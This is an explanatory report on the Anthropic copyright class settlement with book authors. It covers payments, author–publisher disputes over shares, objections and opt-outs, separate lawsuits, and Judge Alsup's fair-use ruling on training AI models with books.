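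The $2,203.56 per title is based on the money in the fund at that point, which Class Counsel expected to be about $1,083 million, including interest. They subtracted 70 percent of their fee, all the approved expenses and service awards, and the whole cost reserve, which left about $991 million for 449,731 titles. The reserve will not be deducted again from the second payment, because all of it came out of this round.

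Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* on 28 November that money was reaching writers. He wrote that the first round covered nearly 450,000 undisputed titles, but that number is the total for all claimed titles, including disputed ones.

An announcement by Bloomsbury suggests that many titles were not paid in the first round. The publisher had 14,087 books on the list, and half of the first payment on all of them would have been about $15.5 million. EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026) reports that the company announced on 7 December that it had received £7.2 million ($9.3 million). If Bloomsbury took half of each payment, that covers about 8,400 titles. The others may have been in dispute, unclaimed or no longer Bloomsbury's.

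As the payment approached, Shelley Powers, an author who blogged about her claims, complained mainly about the process. In *Anthropic Settlement*, Powers (2026) published an email she had sent to the administrator on 1 October. Seven of her titles were still listed as disputed, although she and her publisher had both confirmed that they agreed. A month later, in another post, she called the process a "continuous torture chamber". Authors who agreed with the shares could ignore the latest notice, but it said so much about how to dispute a payment that she thought authors might believe they had to do something to get paid.

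Class Counsel will eventually publish an accounting that lists every claimant and the total each received, as Pawlak reported in *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026). Authors will then be able to compare their payments.

### The payment and a year's income

Whether $1,590 is a lot depends on what a writer normally earns. In the Authors Guild's 2023 income survey, full-time authors earned a median of $10,000 from their books in 2022. The median for all respondents, including part-time authors, was $2,000.

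For a full-time author with the median book income, half the payment for a title, with the other half going to the publisher, equals about eight weeks' book income before tax. If the author owns the title outright, the payment equals nearly four months' book income. For the median author in the whole survey, even the half payment is about 80 percent of a year's book income, mainly because that income is so low. The survey figures are four years older than the payments, so inflation makes the payments look somewhat larger relative to income than they are.

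Class members may also earn more than the survey respondents, because each has at least one book with a timely copyright registration, which many small presses and self-published authors neglect. The number of listed titles matters even more. Powers had claimed at least nine. A writer with nine would receive about $14,300 if each payment were split equally, well over a year's book income for the median full-time author. But the payment comes only once, and for a writer with one shared title it would be less than a sixth of that median annual income.

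## Why did authors and publishers quarrel over the shares?

Authors and publishers quarrelled because both had a legal claim to the same payment and, in September 2026, many authors found that their publishers had claimed too much of it. Publishers blamed mistakes and withdrew many of those claims. Disputes over textbooks and long-forgotten books were harder to settle because publishers had a better legal case for those books.

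### Why publishers are in the class

Publishers are in the class because an exclusive licence makes them the legal owners of the publishing right, with authors as its beneficial owners, according to the Authors Guild's guide. Some people still doubted that publishers should receive anything. Writer Beware asked early on whether AI training was a new right that older contracts had never given to publishers. That argument would be stronger in a case about training than in one about pirated copies, because authors had licensed the right to make copies to their publishers.

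Lea Bishop, a law professor, objected to the publishers' share on other grounds. In a filing reproduced in Writer Beware's April update, *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), she argued that the damages "are not theirs to recover" and that this was why publishers had not brought the case. The court refused her request to speak at the final hearing because she was not a class member.

Publishing contracts mostly support the publishers. In *Supp Brief ISO Motion for Prelim Approval of Class Settlement* (2025), Class Counsel told the court that trade and university press contracts normally divide the proceeds of a copyright lawsuit equally. The contracts of Bartz, Graeber and Johnson do too. But the brief also cites contracts under which a party that sues alone keeps all the proceeds, and the three authors did sue alone. An author relying on such a clause would have had to argue that the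 publishers' later help with the case didn't count.

### Who gets what

The equal split for trade and university press books was a default, and either the author or the publisher could claim a different share. If both accepted the split, the administrator could pay them without looking at a contract. Class Counsel worked out the default with the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers, and both groups supported it.

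Educational books have no default split because authors and publishers could not agree on one. Their authors often transfer the whole copyright and keep only a right to royalties, and their contracts rarely cover money from lawsuits, so each claimant had to state in good faith what share they were owed.

Many educational publishers used the royalty rate to divide the settlement money. If a contract pays the author 10 percent of sales, the publisher claims 90 percent of the settlement money, according to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026). The author would then get about $306 per title instead of $1,532 from an equal split.

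The case for splitting the settlement by royalty rate is that both sides agreed to that rate. But authors accept a low rate partly because the publisher pays to edit, print and sell the book, and the publisher doesn't have to print or sell anything more to receive settlement money.

Authors and publishers even argued over which books counted as educational. In a comment on Writer Beware's September 2026 post *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, a writer of "For Dummies" guides complained that Wiley was claiming 90 percent. Wiley had replied that the guides were educational because they were instructive, and had cited its "substantial editorial and production investment". The writer answered that ordinary bookshops sell the guides, while the settlement's definition refers to educational and professional markets. The objection is fair, but the definition depends on the kind of publisher, and Class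 Counsel's brief lists John Wiley & Sons as an education publisher.

Authors who published through a trade or educational house can still receive the full payment if their contract has ended. This often happens through reversion, in which the publisher returns the publishing rights to the author. According to Writer Beware's *Reversion Redux*, most contracts require the author to ask for reversion, and the publisher can then reprint the book instead. Many contracts also lack a useful definition of "out of print", so a publisher with an e-book on sale may never have to return the rights. An author who had never asked for reversion stood to receive about $1,500 less per title from the settlement.

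The Authors Guild says that authors whose rights reverted to them before 10 August 2022, the settlement's download date, should receive the full payment, depending on their contracts. If the rights reverted later, the publisher may still have a valid claim to half, because it owned them when Anthropic copied the book. Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware complained that nobody had made this clear when authors were filing their claims.

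### Mistaken claims

In the first days of September 2026, the administrator opened an online portal where claimants could check one another's claims. Authors began writing to Strauss at once. Most of the reports she published in Writer Beware were of two kinds:

- Publishers had claimed 50 or 100 percent of books whose rights had reverted, where they should get nothing. Authors named HarperCollins, Harlequin, Hachette, Macmillan, Penguin Random House, Simon & Schuster and Bloomsbury, among others.
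- Publishers had claimed 100 percent of books still in print, where they should get half. Authors named Kensington, Scholastic, Abrams, Chronicle Books and several university presses, including Columbia and Johns Hopkins.

The lists are based on authors' own reports, and some of the claims may have been valid because the rights reverted after August 2022. Others were plainly wrong. One author said HarperCollins, which owns Harlequin, had claimed half the money for seven books whose rights had reverted to the author between 1996 and 2008. Another found claims on 16 reverted books.

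The publishers who answered said they had made mistakes. Kensington's chief executive, Steve Zacharius, blamed a misunderstanding about the bulk claim form. George Sandison of Titan Books said his company had tried to remove reverted titles from its bulk claim and wanted to correct any it had missed. By 8 September, authors were reporting that HarperCollins had dropped its claims on reverted Harlequin books. On 10 September, the administrator emailed authors to say that certain publishers had meant to choose the default split and that it was changing those publishers' claims.

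The portal also showed claims in the names of 14 literary agencies, although agents do not own rights in the books they sell. Several of the agencies said they had not filed any claims. One agent suspected that publishers had copied the agency's name from the contract clause on where to send payments.

Most of the 100 percent claims on books in print were probably mistakes. Many unconnected publishers made them, and several gave up the extra money as soon as someone asked. But an author who had not filed a claim depended on the publisher's, and if the publisher claimed everything, the author would get nothing unless somebody noticed.

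Corrections were slow too. In an update of 5 November, Strauss wrote that she and other authors kept making the same changes in the portal and finding the old mistakes there on their next visit. The trade newsletter Publishers Lunch had reported that this happened because staff had to review every correction by hand. The administrator had not told claimants this at the start.

### Shelley Powers's experience

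Shelley Powers had asked on 1 October why seven of her titles were still in dispute. Three days later she got a useful answer by email from Jennifer Keough, chief executive of JND Legal Administration, which administers the settlement. Powers learned that JND had applied her changes and that several books had moved into agreement, although the portal still showed most of them in dispute. She forwarded the email to her publisher, which had known no more than she had.

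Powers had been ready to go to court. She had drafted a filing and knew how to submit it without a lawyer, which few authors would know how to do. Claimants were meant to "meet and confer" about their disagreements, but the portal did not give contact details for everyone involved. She described the result as "throw something at it and hope it sticks". A company she did not recognise, Forgotten Books, had also claimed to be a publisher of one of her titles.

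By 15 November, one of Powers's books had gone from agreement back into dispute, which she blamed entirely on a confusion over names. In the records for another book, one person's name was spelled four ways. She suggested to Keough that Claude might help sort out the names.

Her experience suggests that some disputes in the portal were not real quarrels. In November, the Authors Guild expected payment in December for disputes that came from errors or involved only rival publishers, but a longer wait where authors and publishers really disagreed.

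### The special master

If claimants cannot agree even with the administrator's help, their dispute goes to Theodore K. Cheng, a special master (someone a court appoints to handle part of a case). Under the final order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he decides how to divide the money according to the law, and nobody can appeal his decisions. The contracts and other papers he receives remain confidential.

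Two objectors argued that the process left out authors' agents and that Cheng would favour publishers. Judge Martínez-Olguín answered that, before appointing Cheng, the court had checked his credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts of interest.

Even if Cheng is entirely impartial, publishers will have an advantage. A publisher with hundreds of disputes can pay one legal team to argue them all, and it will learn from each decision. An author with only one disputed book will have no earlier decisions of their own to learn from.

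Kim Pawlak, executive director of the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, made much the same complaint to the court in late October. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reported that many of the association's members had found their publishers claiming 85 to 95 percent. Some of these books were out of print and the rights had reverted, so the author might be owed everything. Some authors no longer had their contracts. Those who did had to interpret publisher-written contracts of 20 or more pages that did not mention AI training or class settlements.

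Pawlak also wrote that a lawyer would probably cost more than an author could win. Raising an author's share from 10 to 50 percent would bring in about $1,225 more per title, enough to pay for a little over two hours of work at the lowest rate Class Counsel charged. The Authors Guild has promised to represent authors before the special master, but only if they are members.

### The appeal to publishers

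On 18 September, the Authors Guild, the textbook authors' association and other writers' groups asked publishers to be more generous than the settlement required. In a statement published by the Authors Guild, *Author Organizations Urge Publishers to Relinquish Anthropic Settlement Claims* (2026), they called the settlement a milestone that "does not come close" to repairing the harm done by AI companies. They asked publishers to give up their claims on books long out of print, even if the rights had not formally reverted, and to spend part of their settlement money on authors whose books the publishers had failed to register.

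The Guild appealed to fairness when it asked publishers to withdraw their claims on books that had not sold a copy in more than ten years. If an author never asked for the rights back, the publisher usually still owns them and can claim its half. A publisher that agreed to the request would lose about $1,500 per book.

Authors whose books were not registered may also have a legal claim. Many contracts require the publisher to register the copyright, and a book that missed the settlement's registration deadlines earns nothing. In *Authors Guild Calls For Info on Books Without Copyright Registration* (Hershberger, 2026), the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, said publishers should pay these authors $1,500, roughly the author's half of a payment. Hershberger noted that some contracts say the publisher "shall" register the book and others only that it "may". An author whose contract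 says "may" would find it much harder to prove a breach.

The Guild then surveyed authors about the problem, and more than 500 replied, listing over 1,400 books. In the Guild's *Survey Results Detail Publishers’ Failure to Register Authors’ Copyrights*, authors said publishers had broken a promise to register 804 of the 864 books for which they answered the question. The Guild warned that this 93 percent failure rate was so high because authors with a complaint were more likely to respond.

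The survey does not show how many of these books would have earned settlement money. Authors could not be sure that Anthropic had downloaded them. Of the 804 books, 321 came out between 2019 and 2025, and any published after the last download in July 2022 could not have qualified even with a perfect registration. The failures were spread across the industry, since authors named nearly 400 imprints in their replies.

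Macmillan had already promised, in a statement that Writer Beware quoted in April, to pay excluded authors what they would have received from the settlement. The company said "this was largely our mistake and we take full responsibility". The promise may be hard to keep, because Macmillan has to work out which unregistered books Anthropic downloaded, and Strauss believed that only one of the two pirate collections was publicly available.

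In *Did Your Publisher Fail to Register Copyright for Your Work*, Friedman called Macmillan the only publisher so far to make such an offer. On 23 November, two months after the joint statement, the Guild's guide still listed no other. Cost may be one reason, because a publisher that failed to register a book also lost its own half of the payment and would have to compensate the author out of other income.

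Publishers were somewhat more accommodating about old books. The Authors Guild found some of them "willing to be flexible" when an author had no reversion letter, and the major publishers set up email addresses for disputes. Two authors with Amazon's publishing arm wrote in comments on Writer Beware that it had given up its share to them. One believed it had done so to avoid a conflict of interest, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

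### Were publishers the big winners?

Strauss gave Bloomsbury as her example when she called publishers the big winners. Bloomsbury told investors on 22 July, in *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved* (2026), that the settlement covered 14,087 of its titles. At half of $3,000 each, they would bring in $21,130,500, or about £16 million. That is more than half of the £29.2 million in net cash that Bloomsbury had at the end of February.

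This is the most Bloomsbury could expect at that rate, because it gets no share for any listed books whose rights had reverted to their authors before the download. Where the money is split equally, its authors together receive as much as the company. Its sum looks so large because it collects for thousands of books, while many authors collect for one or two.

Publishers also helped authors get paid. When Class Counsel filed their brief in September 2025, they had an author's address for 81 percent of the listed books. They expected records from publishers that had already agreed to share them to raise this to 93 percent. Several of Strauss's readers said their publishers had never contacted them, but the administrator may have reached some of those authors through the publishers' records.

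Strauss may still be right about the total. Pawlak estimated that educational authors make up about a quarter of the class. If a quarter of the titles are educational, and publishers receive 90 percent of the money for those and half of the rest, they would take 60 percent of the payments. Books that belong entirely to their authors would lower that figure, bringing it down to half if they made up about a fifth of all the titles and none were educational.

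## How many authors objected or left, and what did the judge answer?

Very few authors objected or opted out. The court received 54 objections or comments, and the administrator counted 350 valid opt-outs, which removed 1,802 books, or 0.37 percent of the list. Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California overruled every objection, and her final order called the class's response "overwhelmingly favorable". Most authors accepted the settlement, though these figures don't measure whether they liked it.

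### What the claims rate shows

The class's lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, wrote that "the class has spoken" in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), filed when owners had claimed 54 percent of the listed books. That share rose to 91.3 percent by 16 April 2026 and was 93 percent in the final count.

Filing a claim is weak evidence that a class member approved of the settlement, because members who disliked it still had good reason to take the money. Courtney Milan, whose post appears in Writer Beware's *Predatory Opt-Outs*, thought the amount was not enough but was as much as authors would ever get.

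The rate also measures books rather than people. The Authors Guild explained that one owner's claim is enough for a book to count. An author who never filed still receives a share if the publisher did. Lea Bishop, the law professor who objected to the publishers' share, warned the court about this. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes her suggestion that publishers might have claimed 55 percent of the list and authors only 5 percent.

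Her example was too pessimistic, because five percent of the list is about 24,000 books, and nearly four authors would have had to claim each one to produce the 90,476 claims that authors had filed by 19 March. But publishers probably do account for much of the late rise in the number of books claimed. On 19 March, Class Counsel counted 99,450 claims from all owners, covering 264,809 books, or fewer than three books per claim, and still expected some of the largest class members to file. The April count was about 176,000 books higher.

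Reports also differ on how many people were involved, because they count different groups. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 possible members, including publishers, and 506,194 of them had at least one notice that did not come back. Veltman wrote of more than 300,000 writers. That is a plausible estimate of all the authors the settlement binds, since it works out to about 1.6 listed books each. A third figure, roughly 120,000 claimants, circulated in April and fits the March count of claims. Even if every claimant were an author, about three-fifths of Veltman's 300,000 writers would not have filed.

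The number of objections is an equally rough guide to discontent. Of the first 41 filings, only 32 came from class members, and some of the 41 supported the settlement. But the count may also understate discontent, because writing to a federal court takes more effort than complaining on a blog, and some objections were slow to become public. Bishop protested in her *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that the lawyers wanted the judge to overrule "objections the public cannot view". Martínez-Olguín unsealed them in April. In July she refused to reject any objection on procedural grounds, partly because Class Counsel had known of other objections and chosen not to file them.

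### "Too low"

Twenty objectors said the settlement paid too little. One was an author named Hampton, who had 25 books at stake. thedam.fm's *Authors file objections to Anthropic book settlement citing misleading notice*, a reposted press release, compared the $75,000 she could expect with the $3.75 million she might win alone. Statutory damages vary so widely that almost any comparison is possible:

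| Award per book | Whole list | Hampton's 25 books |
|---|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million | $5,000 |
| $750, the ordinary minimum and most common award | $362 million | $18,750 |
| About $3,000, the settlement | $1.5 billion | $75,000 |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72 billion | $3.75 million |

The settlement is about four times what the most common award would have produced and about 2 percent of the maximum. A one-in-fifty chance of winning the maximum would therefore have had about the same expected value as the settlement.

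Martínez-Olguín replied that the objectors had not made "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial". The class could have lost in several ways. Anthropic had already asked the appeals court to review the class certification. A jury might have found facts that supported Anthropic's fair use defence, which would have left the authors with nothing. It might also have found that the infringement was innocent, which could have reduced the award to $200 a book. Even if the authors had won, appeals could have delayed payment for years.

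A very large award would have been risky too. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, courts can refuse to enforce damages that are wildly out of proportion to the wrong. That risk grows when a sum meant for one work is multiplied by nearly half a million. Martínez-Olguín quoted an earlier ruling, which warned that winning several billion dollars at trial could itself be a "major risk" for class members. An award of $72 billion would be unlikely to survive an appeal, so the one-in-fifty calculation does little to support the objectors' case.

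Class Counsel also made a weaker argument, quoting Judge Alsup's remark that damages might have been as low as "$1 or $5 or $10" a book because Anthropic could lawfully have bought cheap copies and scanned them. But every listed book qualified for statutory damages, so a winning class would have received at least $200 a book.

The judge answered Hampton's comparison well, but the reply is less of an answer to objectors who wanted the settlement to deter AI companies. One wrote that it would be "cheaper to steal human IP and settle later than to license it fairly". Others argued that Anthropic had gained more from the piracy than it was paying. Martínez-Olguín weighed the settlement against what the class might have won in court, and did not discuss whether $1.5 billion was enough to change a company's behaviour.

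### "Too narrow"

The final order lists 29 people and companies who objected to the class definition or the Works List, more than the number who complained about the amount. Eight were Italian publishers. Others had written journal articles, which have no ISBN. Amy Schapiro objected that the class excluded staff of federal agencies even when their books had nothing to do with their jobs. Class Counsel sympathised with her, but said Alsup had added the exclusion and they could not change it.

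Class Counsel treated these complaints as evidence in the settlement's favor. They quoted a ruling on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in which another judge described people "clamoring to get in" to a settlement.

Martínez-Olguín gave the excluded authors a legal answer. People outside a class have no standing to object, because they keep all their claims.

That is correct, but many of those claims may be worth very little. An author who did not register a book in time must prove an actual loss, and Alsup's "$1 or $5 or $10" is a serious estimate of that loss. If a court valued it at the price of one used copy, hardly any lawyer would take the case. Bishop estimated that the class left out more than two million foreign works. Their owners can sue in the United States without registering, but they also need a timely registration to seek statutory damages.

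An author named Pinder had registered more than forty books together under a single number and complained that "all 40+ of these books are collapsed into a single 'claimable Work'". One work pays $3,063 before interest, while forty would have paid more than $122,000. Martínez-Olguín answered that the release covers only listed works, which should mean that Pinder can still sue over the rest. But Class Counsel had told her that the registration number defines a listed work, and all of Pinder's books share that number, so Anthropic could argue that the release covers all of them. The order does not address that possibility.

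### The notice and the lawyers' pay

Hampton and another author, Chakanga, filed nearly identical objections through the same lawyer. They called the class notice "a tool of suppression" that steered authors into the settlement by obscuring what their claims might be worth. Martínez-Olguín pointed out that the notice gave the full range of damages, from $200 to $150,000, and explained how to opt out.

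Alsup had made a similar complaint. According to MLex's *US judge orders Anthropic plaintiffs to make settlement opt-out option more prominent* (2025), he found in November 2025 that Class Counsel had "steered" the whole process towards claims and away from opting out. He ordered them to disable the claim form and much of the settlement website, and said the two choices "must be equal in dignity". Hampton and Chakanga were therefore objecting to a notice the court had already made the lawyers correct, and Martínez-Olguín relied on that history when she overruled them.

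The judge's answer on the notice's reach was less complete. Pierce Story objected that the administrator had found only 66 percent of the authors on the list. Class Counsel and the judge replied that notices had reached possible owners of 99.5 percent of the books. Both figures could be right, because a book counted as reached if a notice reached its publisher. Class Counsel said that if another owner's claim named authors the first mailing had missed, the administrator would send them a notice, allow 70 more days to file, and pay their share even if they did nothing.

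Martínez-Olguín accepted two late opt-outs, from an aunt and nephew who had written a book together. The aunt, Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, said she had received no translation of the notice. She learned of the settlement from a friend one day after the deadline and then had a stroke. The judge refused the other late requests. One came from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, who waited until 30 June although the administrator had mailed him three notices.

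The eight objectors who complained about the lawyers' fees came closest to getting what they wanted. Judge Martínez-Olguín cut the fee and overruled their objections "in light of the reduced award". She also said, quoting another ruling, that the objections "lack appreciation for the jurisprudence" on how class actions are paid for. She cut the fee because of the size of the fund, so the objectors may have had little influence on that decision.

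### Stronger remedies or a trial

Some objectors wanted Anthropic to change how it builds and uses its models. Stewart wanted Claude to credit authors as its sources, and others a licensing scheme. DesJardins asked the judge to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books. James Sills wanted the company to destroy every book its models use.

Martínez-Olguín answered that such requests "go beyond the scope of this Settlement", without saying whether the objectors' ideas were good. A judge can approve or reject a settlement but cannot add terms to it. Rejecting this one would not have won DesJardins a ban on scanning either, because Alsup had already ruled that scanning purchased books was lawful.

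Liz Hyder disputed Anthropic's statement that it had kept the pirated files out of its commercial models. She argued that one of the models "outputs entire books". Class Counsel replied that she had not identified any pirated book the model reproduced, and that Anthropic could lawfully have used its scans. Hyder's objection failed, but the judge made no finding on whether the commercial models had used the pirated files.

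Objectors also disagreed about the scope of the release. Robert Sappington thought it was too broad, because Anthropic might keep using models trained on his work. Story called it "overly narrow in scope", because it freed Anthropic only from liability for past conduct. The judge told Story that a narrow release was good for authors, because it let them keep more of their claims.

One objector, Ruden, asked the court to make the two sides go to trial. Martínez-Olguín listed the risks again and quoted a ruling that class members who "would prefer to go to trial despite those risks" cannot prevent approval. Ruden may have been more willing to take those risks, and the judge's answer doesn't show that this was a mistake. The settlement gave authors like Ruden the right to opt out and sue on their own.

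### ClaimsHero

The loudest campaign for opting out came from ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm with no part in the case. In the autumn of 2025 it began advertising to authors on social media, promising "up to $150,000" and a three-minute form. *Third-Party Law Firm Encourages Authors to Opt-Out of Anthropic Settlement* (Hershberger, 2025) reported that in early November the plaintiffs asked the court to stop what they called a "bait-and-switch scheme". Authors who clicked "Start Claim" thought they were applying for settlement money. By signing up, they authorised ClaimsHero to take their books out of the settlement, which also removed any co-author or publisher from it.

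The Authors Guild warned writers in *Predatory Opt-Out Scheme ClaimsHero Targets Anthropic Settlement Participants* (2025) that ClaimsHero had never litigated in federal court. The firm changed its button to read "Opt Out Today" but kept advertising.

At a hearing on 13 November, Alsup rebuked ClaimsHero for luring authors out of the settlement, calling its tactics "a fraud of immense proportions". He suspected the firm of collecting opt-outs to press Anthropic for a better deal, which he said would be "extortion". ClaimsHero maintained that it had acted in good faith. Alsup gave it 48 hours to correct its website and end the advertising, and demanded the names of the writers who had signed up. On 25 November he ordered it to tell prospective clients that they could end up with nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams ‘Hold-Up Artist’ in $1.5 Billion Anthropic Pact* (2025). In the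 same period, he also rebuked Class Counsel for steering authors into the settlement.

The firm kept recruiting. In emails that Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware received between February and April 2026, it said more than 1,000 authors and publishers had signed up. That is far more than the 350 valid opt-outs, perhaps because an author could take Anthropic's money and still sue other AI companies. By July the firm was offering up to $750,000 a book on its website, which would require the maximum award from each of five companies.

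### Why some authors sued alone

The best-known authors to leave the class are John Carreyrou, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist, and the five writers who sued with him. On 22 December 2025 they sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity, accusing them of a "deliberate act of theft" (Levy, 2025, *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*). Their lawyers had represented ClaimsHero, which recruited clients for the suit, in Alsup's court.

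Carreyrou's group of six chose not to file a class action because they wanted "full control of their case" and a jury to set damages for each book. They said class settlements let companies dispose of valuable claims "for pennies on the dollar". The $3,000 payment is two cents on the dollar compared with the $150,000 maximum, but it is four times the most common award.

Authors who sue alone avoid some of the risks that Martínez-Olguín described. They do not need to keep a class together, and their total damages would be much smaller. Even the maximum award for all 1,802 withdrawn books would be about $270 million, so a due process challenge would be harder to make than one against a $72 billion award. But they have given up a guaranteed payment, and their lawyers will take part of anything they win. An award of $750 a book would leave them worse off than if they had stayed in the settlement.

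Daniel Benjamin Gilbert wanted to keep his publisher, Wiley, from sharing the money. His contract says that if he asks Wiley to pursue an infringement and gets no help, he may sue at his own expense and keep everything he recovers. Gilbert says he gave Wiley thirty days to decide and heard nothing. Wiley later told him it had filed a claim in the settlement, but his opt-out had already removed the book. He sued Anthropic in May 2026. If he wins, Wiley could still argue that its settlement claim counted as pursuing the infringement.

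The largest of these suits, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, began on 17 June 2026 with 100 authors, estates and publishers. Some had opted out on time, while others were asking to opt out late. The plaintiffs are also suing Dario Amodei and Ben Mann personally, and they accuse the defendants of downloading pirated copies and uploading them to other users. Each plaintiff wants a separate jury trial. In July, Strauss estimated that the three suits together represented about a third of the writers who had opted out.

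The lawsuit by Carreyrou's group had grown to include Apple and Nvidia, but in June 2026 a judge ruled that the writers must pursue the companies in separate lawsuits. The companies had asked for the split, according to Berg (2026) in *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

The case against Anthropic continues. On 1 October the two sides told the court that they had chosen private mediation and asked for a deadline of 14 June 2027, as PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) reported. The court requires the parties to choose a way to try to resolve their dispute, so the filing does not mean that Anthropic has made an offer.

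## Why may AI companies still train on books they buy?

AI companies may still train on books they buy because Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training was fair use, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review his decision. But other courts don't have to follow Alsup, because he was a trial judge. Two days after his ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta but wrote that authors will often win such cases if they bring better evidence. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time and found against the developer of a legal search engine.

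### The four factors

Alsup's order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), follows the test in section 107 of the Copyright Act. A judge must consider four factors:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
- The nature of the copyrighted work.
- How much of the work the user copied.
- The effect on the work's market or value.

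The judge weighs the factors together, so a use can be fair even if one of them counts against it.

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single use, training, which excused every copy it made along the way. The authors replied that building a permanent library was a use of its own. Alsup agreed with the authors, and so he judged the training copies, the scans of bought books and the pirated library separately:

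| Factor | Training copies | Scans of bought books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the order, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, lists the outcome as "Mixed Result". The Authors Guild also called the decision mixed.

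### Why training was fair use

Anthropic made a working copy of each book it chose for training, then a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers. It then turned the text into tokens, which are short pieces of text represented by numbers, and copied those repeatedly during training. The authors said the finished model also held a compressed copy of each book and could have reproduced it almost word for word, and Alsup assumed they were right.

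Judge William Alsup called the training "spectacularly" transformative, meaning in copyright law that it had a new purpose or character. Anthropic had used the books to work out statistical relationships between pieces of text, so that a model could write something new. Even if the model had memorised text from the books, Anthropic used software to filter its output before it reached the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Alsup compared this with Google Books, which copied whole books to make them searchable but showed readers only snippets.

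The authors had argued that training a model was like training a person to write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but concluded that they could not. People may have to pay to get hold of a book, he wrote, but making them pay each time they read it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable".

The authors also said that Anthropic had wanted their creative expression, and the evidence supported them, since the company valued books for "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of". Alsup answered that copyright does not protect methods and concepts, so a person may lawfully read the modern classics, memorise them and imitate a blend of their best writing.

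His weakest answer was to the argument that computers should not be allowed to do everything people do. He mostly explained why the one decision the authors cited, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, was different. He said little about why a company's software should have the same freedom as a human reader, who does not normally make several copies of a novel before reading it.

In weighing the amount copied, Alsup cared less that Anthropic had copied entire books than how much of their text reached the public, and the authors did not claim that any did. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, for instance by paying staff to write good examples. But the law only requires copying to be reasonably necessary, and a model needs billions of words. Even a training set made up mostly of other texts would have needed hundreds of thousands of books.

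Only the nature of the works counted against training, because the authors' books were expressive and Anthropic had chosen them for that reason.

### Why Anthropic could scan the books it bought

Alsup allowed the scanning for a much narrower reason. The buyer of a printed book may keep it or dispose of it, and Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one that took up less space and was easier to search. The number of copies stayed the same, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company received the files. He compared the scans to putting journal articles on microfilm and to recording a television programme to watch later.

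Alsup assumed that the authors could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies than for paper ones, but held that copyright doesn't give owners a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

This reasoning would not protect a company that scanned books and then shared the files, and it would be harder to apply to a company that also kept the paper copies. E-books could raise other questions, because shops usually sell them under licence terms that restrict copying.

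The decision is a problem for authors because, if Alsup is right, a company can train on a novel for the price of a used paperback, and the author earns nothing from the sale. Anthropic is paying far more for its pirated copies, at $3,000 a title, which helps explain why some authors care more about this ruling than about the settlement money.

### Why the pirated library was different

Alsup found that all four fair use factors counted against the pirated library. Anthropic's own lawyer had told him that you cannot "just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and take any textbook you want. Alsup did not accept that the library was only for training, because Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them. Each pirated copy also replaced one Anthropic could have bought.

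Anthropic argued that the loss from any one book was too small to matter. Alsup replied that a judge must consider what would happen if the law allowed everyone to take books without paying. He quoted Anthropic's lawyer, who had said this would "destroy" the academic publishing market. Buying the books later did not cancel the infringement, though it might have reduced the damages.

Alsup treated the training as fair use even for books that came from pirate sites, and treated downloading and keeping those books as a separate wrong. Veltman summarised the result as permission to train on copyrighted works as long as the company pays for them. That is sensible advice for a company, but the training ruling did not depend on payment.

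Alsup did not decide whether a company may download a pirated book, train on it and delete it at once, without building a library. He wrote that piracy of books available for sale was "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even then, but said he did not need to decide the case on that rule. His remark is therefore a strong warning to other companies and not a holding.

### "Put us out of a job"

Bartz told Veltman that fair use makes little sense when companies use models to produce texts that compete with human authors' books. Her complaint that the models serve to "put us out of a job" falls under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Her lawyers also argued to Alsup that training would lead to an explosion of competing works.

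Alsup assumed that training AI on the authors' books would lead to a flood of competing works, but he still ruled against them on training. He wrote that their complaint was no different from objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright law exists to encourage original writing, not to protect authors from competition. Under his reasoning, evidence of lost sales would not have helped Bartz unless the competing books copied hers.

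The comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write is sound as a point about what copyright covers. A thriller writer can't sue a rival who learned to build suspense from her novels, even if the rival takes many of her readers. But the comparison describes the market less well, because a schoolchild takes years to become a novelist and may then write a book a year, while one person with a language model can produce a draft in an afternoon. A rule that does little harm when people learn from books may therefore do much more harm when machines do.

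Alsup also rejected the authors' claim that they had lost licence fees. In the spring of 2024 Tom Turvey, whom Anthropic had hired from Google's book-scanning project, sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licensing books for training. He let the conversations lapse, although another large technology company soon reached a deal with a publisher. Alsup assumed that a market for such licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to that market.

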